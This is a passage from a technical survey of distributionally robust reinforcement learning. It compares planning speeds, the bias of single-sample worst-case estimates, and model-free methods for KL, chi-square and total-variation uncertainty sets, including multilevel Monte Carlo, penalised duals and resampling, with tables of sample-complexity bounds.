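again a search over one number, with $\alpha$ in the role of $1/\lambda$. Each action has its own search, so the coupling between actions reduces to adding up a few numbers. Ignoring tolerances, a full update takes time of order $S^2A\log A$ for KL and $S^2A\log S$ for chi-square and total variation. For chi-square the best earlier figure was $S^{4.5}A$.

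Ho and colleagues timed their code against MOSEK, a leading commercial solver, on an eight-core desktop processor, averaging over 50 random problems of each size. For a KL set with 100 states and 100 actions, one robust Bellman update took 22 milliseconds with their code and 3.4 seconds with MOSEK. With 300 states and 300 actions, the times were 176 milliseconds and 216 seconds. For a chi-square set at the larger size, they were 26 milliseconds and 1.9 seconds. An earlier first-order method, which solves the inner games roughly at first and more accurately as value iteration proceeds, took about 1.5 seconds for its third update on the larger KL problem and 4.3 seconds for its fifth.

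At a discount factor of 0.9, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps, or about 12 seconds at 176 milliseconds per sweep. The same sweeps would take about four hours with MOSEK. The test problems were random and dense, meaning that every next state was possible after every action, so they show how the running time grows but not whether the resulting policies perform well. The larger problems had 27 million transition probabilities, and the algorithm read all of them in every sweep.

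## The case that these sets are impractical without a model

The fast planning methods all use a stored table of nominal probabilities. A learner with only a simulator or a log of transitions has no such table, and between 2017 and 2021 several groups argued that this made the theory hard to use. Some of their objections apply to any algorithm, and others only to the algorithms available at the time.

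### Where the sets come from, and whether they scale

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) raised two objections to uncertainty sets over transition probabilities. It was unclear how to obtain the sets, and whether the methods would extend to neural networks, since existing analyses covered only tables and linear approximations.

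A vehicle, one of their examples, illustrates the first objection. An engineer may well know how much its mass, tyre pressure and traction vary. But a divergence ball needs a number such as the largest KL divergence between the simulated and real next-state distributions, for every state and action. To convert a range of masses into that number, the engineer would have to compute the next-state distributions for each mass, which requires a model. The confidence regions of Wiesemann and colleagues can be built from data, but they cover sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the gap between a simulator and a road. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) chose the size of their sets by tenfold cross-validation. The scores varied erratically with the size, which they attributed to a small sample.

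The dual forms are hard to use with neural networks because they need a search over $\lambda$ or $\eta$ for each state-action pair. A learner with a table can store one such number per pair, but a learner whose states are camera images may never see the same pair twice. By the time Tessler and colleagues wrote their paper, deep-learning researchers had trained robust policies against adversaries or under varied simulator settings. Tessler and colleagues accepted that this seemed to work well, but noted that it required control of the simulator and came without guarantees. They proposed putting the uncertainty in the agent's actions instead.

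Five years later, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) still wrote, in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, that existing methods often scaled poorly to high-dimensional problems. They found no robust-MDP method suitable for a like-for-like comparison, and instead compared their method with domain randomisation, which trains under varied simulator parameters. Their method runs on neural networks, but it has to draw several next states from the same state and action.

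### What a single next state can reveal

The statistical obstacle is more fundamental. The learner has no samples from the worst model in the set and does not know which model that is. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020) calls drawing samples from every model in the set "clearly infeasible". The learner therefore has to work out the worst case using samples from the nominal model.

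The simplest way is to treat the observed next state as certain, centre the ball on it, and compute the worst case over that ball. The table shows the results for the example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, at radius 0.1.

| Observed next state | KL or chi-square | Total variation | MMD, identity kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 (probability 0.7) | 10 | 9.0 | 9.29 |
| Worth 5 (probability 0.2) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.65 |
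| Worth 0 (probability 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these estimates | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.43 |
| True worst-case mean | 6.39 (KL), 6.95 (chi-square) | 7.0 | 7.29 |

KL and chi-square balls never add new states, so a ball around a single state contains only that state. Each estimate is therefore the observed value, and the estimates average to the nominal mean, 8.0. A learner using these targets would be running ordinary Q-learning, with no robustness, whatever the radius. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* for a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-square.

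Total variation does better because nature can still move a tenth of the probability to the worst state. The estimate still understates the loss because that move lowers the value by 1.0 when the observed state is worth 10, but by only 0.5 when it is worth 5 and by nothing when it is worth 0. The average of 7.2 is the exact worst case for a smaller set, in which nature has a 0.1 chance of replacing the next state, whatever that state would have been.

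All the averages in the table are too high because the worst-case mean is a convex function of the nominal distribution. It is convex because it is the maximum of many dual expressions, each linear in the nominal distribution when $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are fixed. By Jensen's inequality, the average worst case over randomly placed centres is then at least the worst case at the true centre. The error therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. It also builds up over time, so an error of $b$ in every expected next value can shift the final values by as much as $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $99b$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

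More samples reduce the bias but do not remove it. If the learner draws two next states and centres a chi-square ball on the pair, the estimate averages 7.53, which recovers a little under half of the missing penalty. By a classical theorem, which *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) restates, a function of an unknown distribution has an unbiased estimator based on $m$ samples only if the function is a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the probabilities. The chi-square worst case contains a square root, the KL worst case is not a polynomial either, and the total variation one has kinks, so no formula based on a fixed number of samples removes the bias completely. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by drawing a random number of samples from a simulator. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) uses a biased estimator and keeps the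 bias small.

Both replies sample several next states from the same state and action. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, report that methods that control the bias this way typically need at least on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples per update to reach accuracy $\epsilon$. Such methods in effect estimate the transition probabilities at each state, so Wang and Zhang do not consider them model-free in the usual sense.

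### The memory a stored model needs

A learner could estimate the whole transition kernel and plan with it, instead of working from single samples. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, object that this requires storing $S^2A$ entries, while a Q-table has only $SA$. All four model-based methods compared by Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, need the $S^2A$ amount of memory.

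Many problems need less memory than this objection implies. A log of ten million transitions can produce at most ten million nonzero entries in the table, and a program need not store the zeros. The objection is strongest when each action can lead to almost any state, or when states are continuous and no finite table can list them.

A learner can also use many samples with little memory by collecting a large batch for one state-action pair, updating that entry of the Q-table, and discarding the batch before moving on. Jiao and Li point out that this assumes a generative model. A robot learning from a single trajectory cannot return to exactly the same situation a thousand times in a row.

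### Learning values for transitions that never happen

Another difficulty is that a robust learner must estimate values under the worst-case transition kernel from data generated by the nominal one. This resembles off-policy learning, in which a learner evaluates one policy from data that another policy generated, but the mismatch arises even when the policy is the same. Wang and Zou called this the "off-transition-kernel" setting and warned that learning may become unstable in it, especially with function approximation.

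When values are stored in a table, the mismatch does not cause instability, because the exact robust operator is a contraction however often the data visit each state. Instability becomes possible when the learner represents values as weighted sums of a few features. After each Bellman update, it must project the result onto the values those features can express, and the projection weights each state by its frequency in the data. In ordinary policy evaluation, with data from the policy itself, the update shrinks distances under that weighting and the projection does not increase them. State frequencies are different under the worst-case kernel, so the robust update can increase distances under the nominal weighting, and repeated updates can make the values grow without bound. In Wang and Zou's experiments, a standard non-robust method for off-policy data sometimes diverged when applied to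 the robust problem.

Roy and colleagues and Panaganti and Kalathil both restored convergence by adding an assumption. They required the discount factor times any probability in the set to be at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the nominal probability of the same next state. The nominal probability may come from a separate exploration policy. In the three-state example, a total variation set of radius 0.1 allows the probability of the worst state to double from 0.1 to 0.2. If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the assumption holds in this example only for discount factors below 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would allow no probability to rise more than about one per cent above its nominal value.

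Panaganti and Kalathil's convergence theorem is stricter still, because it requires the fixed fraction to be below one half. Summing the assumption over next states shows that the fraction is at least the discount factor, so the theorem covers only discount factors below one half, while practitioners typically use values above 0.9. In Panaganti and Kalathil's experiments, however, the algorithm converged to a robust policy even when the theorem's conditions failed, so the method may work in more cases than the theorem covers.

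*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) observed that existing analyses still either tied the discount factor to the uncertainty set or assumed extra structure in the transitions. Its analysis avoids this problem by using the contraction of the exact robust operator instead of the projected one.

### A proxy set and the price of using it

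Roy and colleagues' 2017 algorithm was an early attempt to learn robust values from one sampled next state per update. They wrote each distribution in the set as $p^0+x$, where $p^0$ is the unknown nominal row and $x$ is a perturbation from a known region $U$, for example all $x$ that sum to zero and have Euclidean length at most $\rho$. The worst-case mean is then the sum of the nominal mean, which a single sample estimates without bias, and the minimum of $\sum_j x_jV(j)$ over $U$.

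There is a catch. Every $p^0+x$ has to be a probability distribution, so $x$ must not push any entry below 0 or above 1. These limits depend on $p^0$. Roy and colleagues dropped them and used a larger proxy region $\widehat U$ that keeps only the limit on length and the zero sum. In terms of rewards, their update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\gamma\min_{x\in\widehat U}\sum_jx_jV(j)\Bigr).$$

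In the example, with $\rho=0.1$, the last term is the Euclidean ball's usual penalty of 0.71 before discounting, for every next state. The average therefore equals the true worst case, 7.29. The method works here because every nominal probability is large enough that the ball contains only valid distributions.

Where the ball does not fit, the proxy set contains "distributions" with negative entries. Roy and colleagues measured the excess by a number $\beta$, the largest distance from any point of $\widehat U$ to the nearest point of $U$, adding up the absolute differences over all entries. An average under true probabilities cannot magnify the difference between two value tables. An average with negative weights can magnify it by a factor of up to $1+\beta$. The proof that the updates converge therefore needs

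$$\gamma(1+\beta)<1.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta$ must be below about 0.11. At 0.99 it must be below about 0.0101.

This requirement is severe, especially in large state spaces. If the nominal probabilities in the example are changed to 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and the radius stays at 0.1, a perturbation can push the last entry down to $-0.082$, which makes $\beta$ about 0.16 and limits the discount factor to 0.86. In a grid world with 10,000 cells, where each move leads to one of four neighbours, almost every entry of a row is zero. Small negative entries spread over thousands of cells bring $\beta$ to about 100 times the radius, so a discount factor of 0.99 requires a radius of about 0.0001 or less. The resulting penalty is at most about one per cent of the standard deviation of the values across cells, so the set provides almost no robustness.

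Convergence does not ensure accuracy either. The theorem bounds the final error by

$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}$$

times the largest robust Q-value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.005$, half the permitted maximum, the bound is 98 per cent of that value. It falls to 11 per cent at $\beta=0.001$.

Roy and colleagues tested the method on small standard problems, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. After each action, they sent the agent to a random state with a small probability. They reported that the robust versions did better than the ordinary ones while the proxy set stayed within the valid distributions, but that performance declined once the set extended beyond them.

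Wang and Zou argued that the discount condition rules out the values people use in practice. They also objected that the proxy set is no longer centred on the simulator's model. This second criticism does not match the 2017 definition, which still adds every perturbation to $p^0$. The proxy set instead drops the limits that keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Obstacles of principle and limits of known algorithms

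The theorem on polynomials applies to every algorithm, but it rules out only an unbiased target computed from a fixed number of samples in a single update. A learner can still keep running estimates over many visits to the same state-action pair, so that the bias fades as learning proceeds. Liang and colleagues used this idea to learn KL and chi-square robust values from a single trajectory. The off-transition-kernel mismatch is also inherent in the problem, but the danger of divergence comes from combining it with function approximation.

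The memory requirement and the discount conditions come from particular algorithms. Jiao and Li have since given a method for total variation balls that learns from a single trajectory and stores only $SA$ entries. Discount conditions have been harder to remove. In May 2026, Wang and Zhang published a one-sample method for small KL balls, but it assumes $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$, which limits the radius $\rho$ to about 0.00005 at a discount factor of 0.99. They describe the condition as mainly a worst-case requirement and report that their results often hold at much larger radii.

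Choosing the uncertainty sets is a modelling problem that better estimators do not solve, because samples from a simulator contain no information about how the real environment differs from the simulator.

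## Learning the worst case from nominal samples in small state spaces

Since 2022, several groups have worked around the sampling bias to learn robust values for KL, chi-square and total variation sets without storing a transition kernel. Their methods keep a table of values and need repeated samples from every state-action pair, so they suit small state spaces.

### Drawing a random number of samples

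Take the earlier example again, with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a KL ball of radius 0.1. Let $W_m$ be the worst-case mean that a learner finds on average when it centres the ball on $m$ sampled next states. Here $W_1=8.0$ and $W_2\approx7.34$, and $W_m$ falls towards the true worst case, 6.39, as $m$ grows. The true value is therefore the first term plus all the later changes:

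$$W_\infty=W_1+(W_2-W_1)+(W_4-W_2)+(W_8-W_4)+\cdots$$

Multilevel Monte Carlo is a statistical technique that estimates such an infinite sum by picking one of the changes at random. In robust Q-learning, each estimate takes four steps:

1. Pick a level $n=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $w_n=g(1-g)^n$, where $g$ is a design parameter.
2. Draw $2^{n+1}$ next states from the simulator.
3. Solve the dual problem three times: with all the samples, with the odd-numbered half and with the even-numbered half. Subtract the average of the two half-sample answers from the full-sample answer, and call the difference $\Delta_n$.
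4. Divide $\Delta_n$ by $w_n$ and add the value of the first sampled next state.

The mean of $\Delta_n$ is $W_{2^{n+1}}-W_{2^n}$, which is one of the changes in the sum. The learner picks level $n$ only a fraction $w_n$ of the time, and dividing by $w_n$ corrects for this, so every change counts once on average. The first next state supplies $W_1$, because a KL ball around a single state contains only that state.

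Suppose $g=\tfrac58$ and the learner picks level 0, which has probability 0.625. It draws two next states, worth 10 and then 0. The half-sample answers are 10 and 0, which average 5, and the worst case for the pair is about 2.80. The difference is −2.20, which becomes −3.52 after division by 0.625, and adding the first state's value of 10 gives an estimate of 6.48. If the states had come in the opposite order, the estimate would have been −3.52, which is lower than the value of any real next state. Single estimates are therefore very noisy, but Q-learning can average out this noise, which it could not do with a bias.

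Liu and colleagues introduced this estimator to robust Q-learning in 2022, with $g$ below one half. Wang and colleagues pointed out a year later that this choice makes the expected number of samples per update infinite. The expected number is

$$\sum_{n\ge0}w_n\,2^{n+1}=2g\sum_{n\ge0}\bigl(2(1-g)\bigr)^n.$$

At $g=0.4$, each level is 0.6 times as likely as the one before but needs twice as many samples, so its contribution to the sum is 1.2 times as large. The sum has no limit. Every single update still ends, but the average cost per update keeps growing as rare, enormous batches turn up. Wang and colleagues repaired this by choosing $g$ between one half and three quarters. At $g=\tfrac58$, each level contributes three quarters as much as the one before, and the expected number of samples is five. (Random rewards need a second estimate of the same kind, which brings the total to ten.)

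The upper limit on $g$ keeps the variance of the estimates finite. A high $g$ makes large levels rare, and dividing by their tiny probabilities can make the estimates vary widely. If the worst-case mean is a smooth function of the sampled frequencies, most of the sampling error in the full batch cancels against the errors in the two halves. The typical size of $\Delta_n$ then halves with each level and its square falls by a factor of four, so the variance is finite as long as $1-g$ exceeds one quarter.

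To ensure smoothness, Wang and colleagues assume that $1-e^{-\rho}\le\tfrac12p_{\min}$, where $\rho$ is the radius and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability of any next state or reward. At $p_{\min}=0.1$, the radius can be at most about 0.051, which gives a worst-case mean of 6.87 in the example. For rewards of at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms as all the bounds below do, the expected number of samples needed to bring every Q-value within $\epsilon$ of the truth is at most

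$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\,p_{\min}^6\,\rho^4}.$$

At $p_{\min}=0.1$, the sixth power multiplies the bound by a million. A radius of 0.05 multiplies it by another 160,000.

This was the first finite bound for a model-free method of this kind, but it gives little indication of how many samples the algorithm uses in practice. Wang and colleagues expected the true dependence on the radius to disappear as the radius shrinks, because the problem then becomes ordinary Q-learning. They also ran an experiment with a radius well outside the range their theory covers. In it, a shop orders stock each day and faces eight equally likely levels of demand, so $p_{\min}$ is one eighth and the assumption allows a radius of about 0.065. They used 0.5, and the error still fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples. Over 300 runs, their version also reached any given error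 with fewer samples than the version with $g$ below one half.

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, removed the radius condition by capping the level. They set $g=\tfrac12$, and when the level exceeds the cap, the learner uses the plain value of one next state. Each level below the cap adds one to the expected number of samples, so this number grows in proportion to the cap, while the bias from capping shrinks exponentially. Their bound for KL balls contains a factor of $p_{\min}^{-2}$, which is 100 at $p_{\min}=0.1$. Their bounds for total variation and chi-square balls do not contain $p_{\min}$.

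For a run of a million updates, the recommended cap is about 40 and an update needs about 40 samples on average, but some batches are far larger. Roughly one update in a million needs two million samples or more, so each state-action pair will have one such batch on average during the run.

The printed formula for total variation also seems to contain an error. Like the KL formula, it starts from the plain value of a next state, but a total variation ball around a single state contains other states too. If the minimum in the dual runs over all states, as in the lemma that Wang, Zou and Wang quote, $W_1$ is 7.2 in the example and the nominal mean is 8.0. The estimate would then average about 7.8 instead of 7.0, however high the cap is. Starting from the single-sample worst case would correct this, and the bound should still hold.

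### Accepting a small bias

*Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* drops the random batch sizes. The learner centres a KL ball on a batch of fixed size for each update and then discards the batch. The remaining bias is inversely proportional to the batch size. The noise depends on the total number of samples, because it averages out over updates. The best compromise is to make both the batch size and the number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, which gives a bound of

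$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\,p_{\min}^3}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the radius, so it stays finite as the radius goes to zero. At $p_{\min}=0.1$, the factor $1/p_{\min}^3$ is 1,000, compared with a million for the earlier $1/p_{\min}^6$. However, the condition on the radius is stricter, requiring $\rho<p_{\min}/24$, or about 0.0042 at $p_{\min}=0.1$. In the example, a ball of that size lowers the mean only from 8 to about 7.69. The paper justifies the restriction by arguing that large radii produce overly conservative policies, and adds that the constant 24 was chosen to simplify the proof.

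At $\gamma=0.9$, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formulas for the batch size and the number of updates give about 10,000 updates for every state-action pair and batches of about a million next states. A million samples would be plenty to estimate a single row of the transition table directly, so the method saves memory but not data.

The variance-reduced version divides learning into epochs. At the start of an epoch, the learner freezes its current table $\bar Q$ and uses a large batch to estimate the robust Bellman operator at $\bar Q$. Call this estimate $\widetilde{\mathcal T}(\bar Q)$. Each update within the epoch draws a smaller batch, which gives a rougher operator $\widehat{\mathcal T}$, and applies it to both tables:

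$$Q\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\bigl(\widehat{\mathcal T}(Q)-\widehat{\mathcal T}(\bar Q)+\widetilde{\mathcal T}(\bar Q)\bigr).$$

The first two terms in the brackets use the same samples, so their errors nearly cancel while $Q$ is close to $\bar Q$, and most of the remaining error comes from the large batch. Each new epoch starts from the improved table and uses a large batch four times the size of the previous one, which halves the error bound with high probability. The sample bound now scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, which reduces it by a factor of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound still includes the third power of $p_{\min}$ and still requires the radius condition.

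### Learning the dual variables alongside the values

A learner that follows a single trajectory cannot collect such batches, but it can keep a dual variable for each state-action pair and adjust it slightly each time it visits that pair.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, found that the ordinary dual is awkward for this purpose because its gradient has no upper bound, which can happen when the multiplier $\lambda$ gets close to zero. They therefore fixed $\lambda$ in advance. Nature may choose any distribution, but it pays a penalty for moving away from the nominal one:

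$$\min_p\;\bigl\{\mathbb E_p[V]+\lambda\,D_f(p\,\|\,p^0)\bigr\}.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes deviations expensive and corresponds to a small radius. Only the dual variable $\eta$ is left to learn. For the chi-square divergence, the penalised worst case is

$$\max_\eta\left\{\eta+\lambda-\frac{\mathbb E_{p^0}\bigl[\max(\eta+2\lambda-V,\,0)^2\bigr]}{4\lambda}\right\}.$$

The expectation is no longer inside a square root, so for any fixed $\eta$ a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expression in braces and of its slope. In the example with $\lambda=5.24$, the best $\eta$ is the nominal mean, 8, and the three possible next states give estimates of 9.81, 4.57 and −3.05, which average 7.48 under the nominal distribution. The worst-case distribution is the same as under a chi-square ball of radius 0.1. Its mean is 6.95, and the penalty accounts for the other 0.52.

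Yang and colleagues prove that for every radius there is a $\lambda$ that gives the same optimal value from a given starting distribution. The ball and penalised problems can still give different values in individual states and favour different actions, because they penalise variance differently. As long as no worst-case probability is pushed to zero, a chi-square ball subtracts $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$ from the nominal mean, while the penalised form subtracts $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(4\lambda)$. If one action's outcomes have four times the variance of another's, its deduction is twice as large under the ball and four times as large under the penalty.

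With a generative model, the learner runs many gradient steps on $\eta$ before each update of the Q-table. The resulting bound on the number of samples grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, so reducing the error tenfold raises the bound 10,000-fold. On a single trajectory, the learner updates both $\eta$ and the Q-table after every transition. The step size shrinks as $t^{-2/3}$ for $\eta$ and faster, as $1/t$, for the Q-table, so the Q-values change slowly enough for $\eta$ to track them.

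The price is slow convergence. For the chi-square penalty with $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$, Yang and colleagues bound the expected error after $t$ steps by a multiple of

$$\frac{\max\{t_{\mathrm{mix}},\,(1-\gamma)^{-2}\}}{\mu_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^3\,t^{1/3}}.$$

$\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share of steps that any state-action pair receives, and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps until the trajectory's starting point has little effect on its current state. Solving for $t$ cubes the other terms, giving $\mu_{\min}^{-9}$ and $\epsilon^{-3}$. Jiao and Li report the same figure in their comparison. At $\mu_{\min}=0.1$, the factor $\mu_{\min}^{-9}$ alone is one billion.

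The algorithm does much better than that in practice. Yang and colleagues tested it on a chain of 10 states with 2 actions, where $\mu_{\min}$ cannot exceed 0.05 and $1/\mu_{\min}^9$ is therefore at least 500 billion. The estimates converged within four million steps when $\lambda$ was large. At $\lambda=0.5$, the most robust setting, learning went badly, which they attribute to numerical problems with the step sizes. Accuracy also fell when the policy that collected the data rarely chose one of the actions.

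For small KL balls, Wang and Zhang obtain the usual square-root rate from one next state per update. They use the approximation

$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[V]\;\approx\;\mathbb E_{p^0}[V]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^0}(V)}.$$

For each state-action pair, the learner keeps a running mean of the next-state value and a running mean of its square, which together give the variance. It updates these averages quickly and the Q-table slowly, and never solves a dual problem. It still needs a generative model, because it samples a next state for every pair in every round.

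Wang and Zhang also prove a central limit theorem. If each state has a single best action, the error after many updates is approximately normal, with an explicit covariance. Researchers could use this to put confidence intervals around learned robust values, which worst-case sample bounds do not provide. However, the guarantee covers only very small balls. At $\gamma=0.99$, the largest ball covered lowers the mean in the example by 0.03.

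The $\ell_p$-norm balls described earlier need none of these techniques when they contain only valid distributions. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* uses this fact in problems where the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward per step.

### Replacing good outcomes with the worst one

Jiao and Li exploit the simple form of the worst case under total variation, where probability $\rho$ moves from the best next states to the worst one. A learner can imitate this by altering the next states it observes. For each state-action pair, it needs a threshold $\tau$ such that next states worth more than $\tau$ have a total probability below $\rho$, while those worth at least $\tau$ have a total probability of at least $\rho$. The learner keeps an observed next state worth less than $\tau$ and replaces one worth more with the lowest-valued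 state in the table. If the state is worth exactly $\tau$, the learner replaces it with whatever probability brings the total moved to $\rho$.

In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the threshold is 10. States worth 10 occur with probability 0.7, so the learner replaces one in seven of them with the state worth 0. The altered next states have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a mean of 7.0, which is exactly the worst case.

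The learner estimates the threshold from earlier visits, by bisection. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the search starts with the interval from −0.1 to 10. Over a batch of visits, the learner counts how often the next state is worth more than the midpoint, 4.95. In the example this happens nine times out of ten, well above $\rho$, so the lower end moves up to 4.95 and the search continues. A threshold that is slightly wrong could move far too much probability, because the share of states above it changes in jumps. The learner therefore keeps both ends of the final interval and the estimated share of states above each. It replaces next states inside the interval with probability

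$$\frac{\rho-\hat p_R}{\hat p_L-\hat p_R},$$

where $\hat p_L$ and $\hat p_R$ are the shares above the lower and upper ends. In the example these are 0.7 and 0, which gives one seventh again.

The threshold also depends on the value estimates, which change during learning. Jiao and Li deal with this by dividing learning into stages and freezing the values at the end of each one. During stage $k$, the learner updates its Q-table with the values from stage $k-2$, whose thresholds it has already estimated, and uses the same transitions to estimate thresholds for the values from stage $k-1$.

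In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiao and Li prove that the number of steps needed on a single trajectory is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

The error falls with the square root of the number of steps, and $\mu_{\min}$ appears only to the first power, which is a factor of 10 at $\mu_{\min}=0.1$. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning has $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ in the first term, so the robust problem is no harder by this measure, and it becomes easier once $\rho$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust bound's first term is ten times smaller than that of ordinary Q-learning.

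Nature can send the process to the worst state with probability $\rho$ from anywhere, so no state's value can be much higher than the worst state's. With these numbers, the gap between the best and worst states is at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary problem. Learning needs fewer samples because the set is so pessimistic that differences between states matter less.

The bound is still larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Model-based planning with a generative model attains the minimum. Plain Q-learning has the same gap in ordinary MDPs, where it has been proved unavoidable, and Jiao and Li conjecture that it is also unavoidable in the robust version. Variance reduction closes the gap in ordinary MDPs, but it is not known whether it would also close it in the robust version.

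The algorithm stores about a dozen numbers per state-action pair, or roughly 1.2 million in the earlier problem, whose full transition table has a billion entries. However, its step sizes and batch sizes depend on $\mu_{\min}$, which a learner would not normally know. The schedule in the proof also spends more than a third of the data on a first stage in which every next-state value is zero, so the learner learns nothing about the future from those transitions. This changes the bound only by a constant factor, but anyone using the method would want a better schedule.

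The replacement trick is specific to total variation, and Jiao and Li leave other sets to future work.

### The bounds compared

The table gives the bounds up to constant and logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1. "One batch" means the learner also stores the samples for a single update and then discards them.

| Method | Set | Data access | Memory | Samples | Condition on the radius |
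|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | KL | Generative model | $SA$ and one batch | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5p_{\min}^6\rho^4}$ | $1-e^{-\rho}\le p_{\min}/2$ |
| Capped multilevel | KL | Generative model | $SA$ and one batch | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5p_{\min}^2}$ | None |
| Capped multilevel | Total variation, chi-square | Generative model | $SA$ and one batch | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$ | None |
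| Fixed batches | KL | Generative model | $SA$ and one batch | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5p_{\min}^3}$ | $\rho<p_{\min}/24$ |
| Variance-reduced | KL | Generative model | $SA$ and one batch | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4p_{\min}^3}$ for $\epsilon\le1$ | $\rho<p_{\min}/24$ |
| Penalised, inner loop | Chi-square penalty, $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$ | Generative model | $SA$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^9}$ | No radius |
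| Penalised, two speeds | Chi-square penalty, $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$ | Single trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{(1-\gamma)^{-6}+t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3}{\mu_{\min}^9\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^9}$ | No radius |
| Running mean and variance | KL, approximated | Generative model | $SA$ | Error of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ updates | $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$ |
| Resampling | Total variation | Generative model | $SA$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}$ | None |
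| Resampling | Total variation | Single trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}+\dfrac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$ | None |

For $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.1$, the first term of the resampling bound for a single trajectory is about ten million steps, while the two-speed bound is at least $10^{27}$. The two methods solve different problems, and the experiments on the 10-state chain suggest that much of the gap comes from how the bounds were proved.

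All these bounds concern the error in the Q-values, and the resulting policy's value can fall short of the robust optimum by up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times that error. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the optimum at $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon$ must be 0.005 instead of 0.1, which multiplies any bound that scales as $\epsilon^{-2}$ by 400. Ten million steps then become four billion, which a fast simulator can supply for a small problem but a physical robot cannot.

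## Extending the sets to neural networks and continuous states

When states are continuous, a learner cannot store separate estimates for every state-action pair. It needs a function, usually a neural network, to estimate values for states it has not visited, and a way to estimate the worst case there. Some researchers have kept the divergence sets and trained a network to solve the dual problem. Others have replaced them with sets that are easier to use with a network.

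### A network for the dual variable

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) builds on fitted Q-iteration, which learns from a fixed log of transitions. Each round uses the current Q-function to compute a target for every recorded transition, then fits a new Q-function to the targets by least squares. The paper uses total variation balls, whose dual has only one unknown.

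That dual contains the lowest value of any state, which nobody can find by searching a continuous space. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a fail state, such as a robot lying on the ground, that gives no reward and that no action can leave. With nonnegative rewards its value is zero, the lowest possible, and the worst-case mean becomes

$$\max_\eta\;\bigl\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{p^0}[\max(\eta-V,0)]\bigr\}.$$

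Every pair still has its own best $\eta$. Their solution is to train a second network $g(s,a)$ that outputs $\eta$, by minimising one average over the whole log:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[\max\bigl(g(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i'),0\bigr)-(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Bigr].$$

If $g$ could take any value at any pair, it would minimise the expected loss by minimising it at each pair separately. One training run therefore replaces a separate search for every pair. Each round of robust fitted Q-iteration first trains $g$ and then fits the Q-function to the targets

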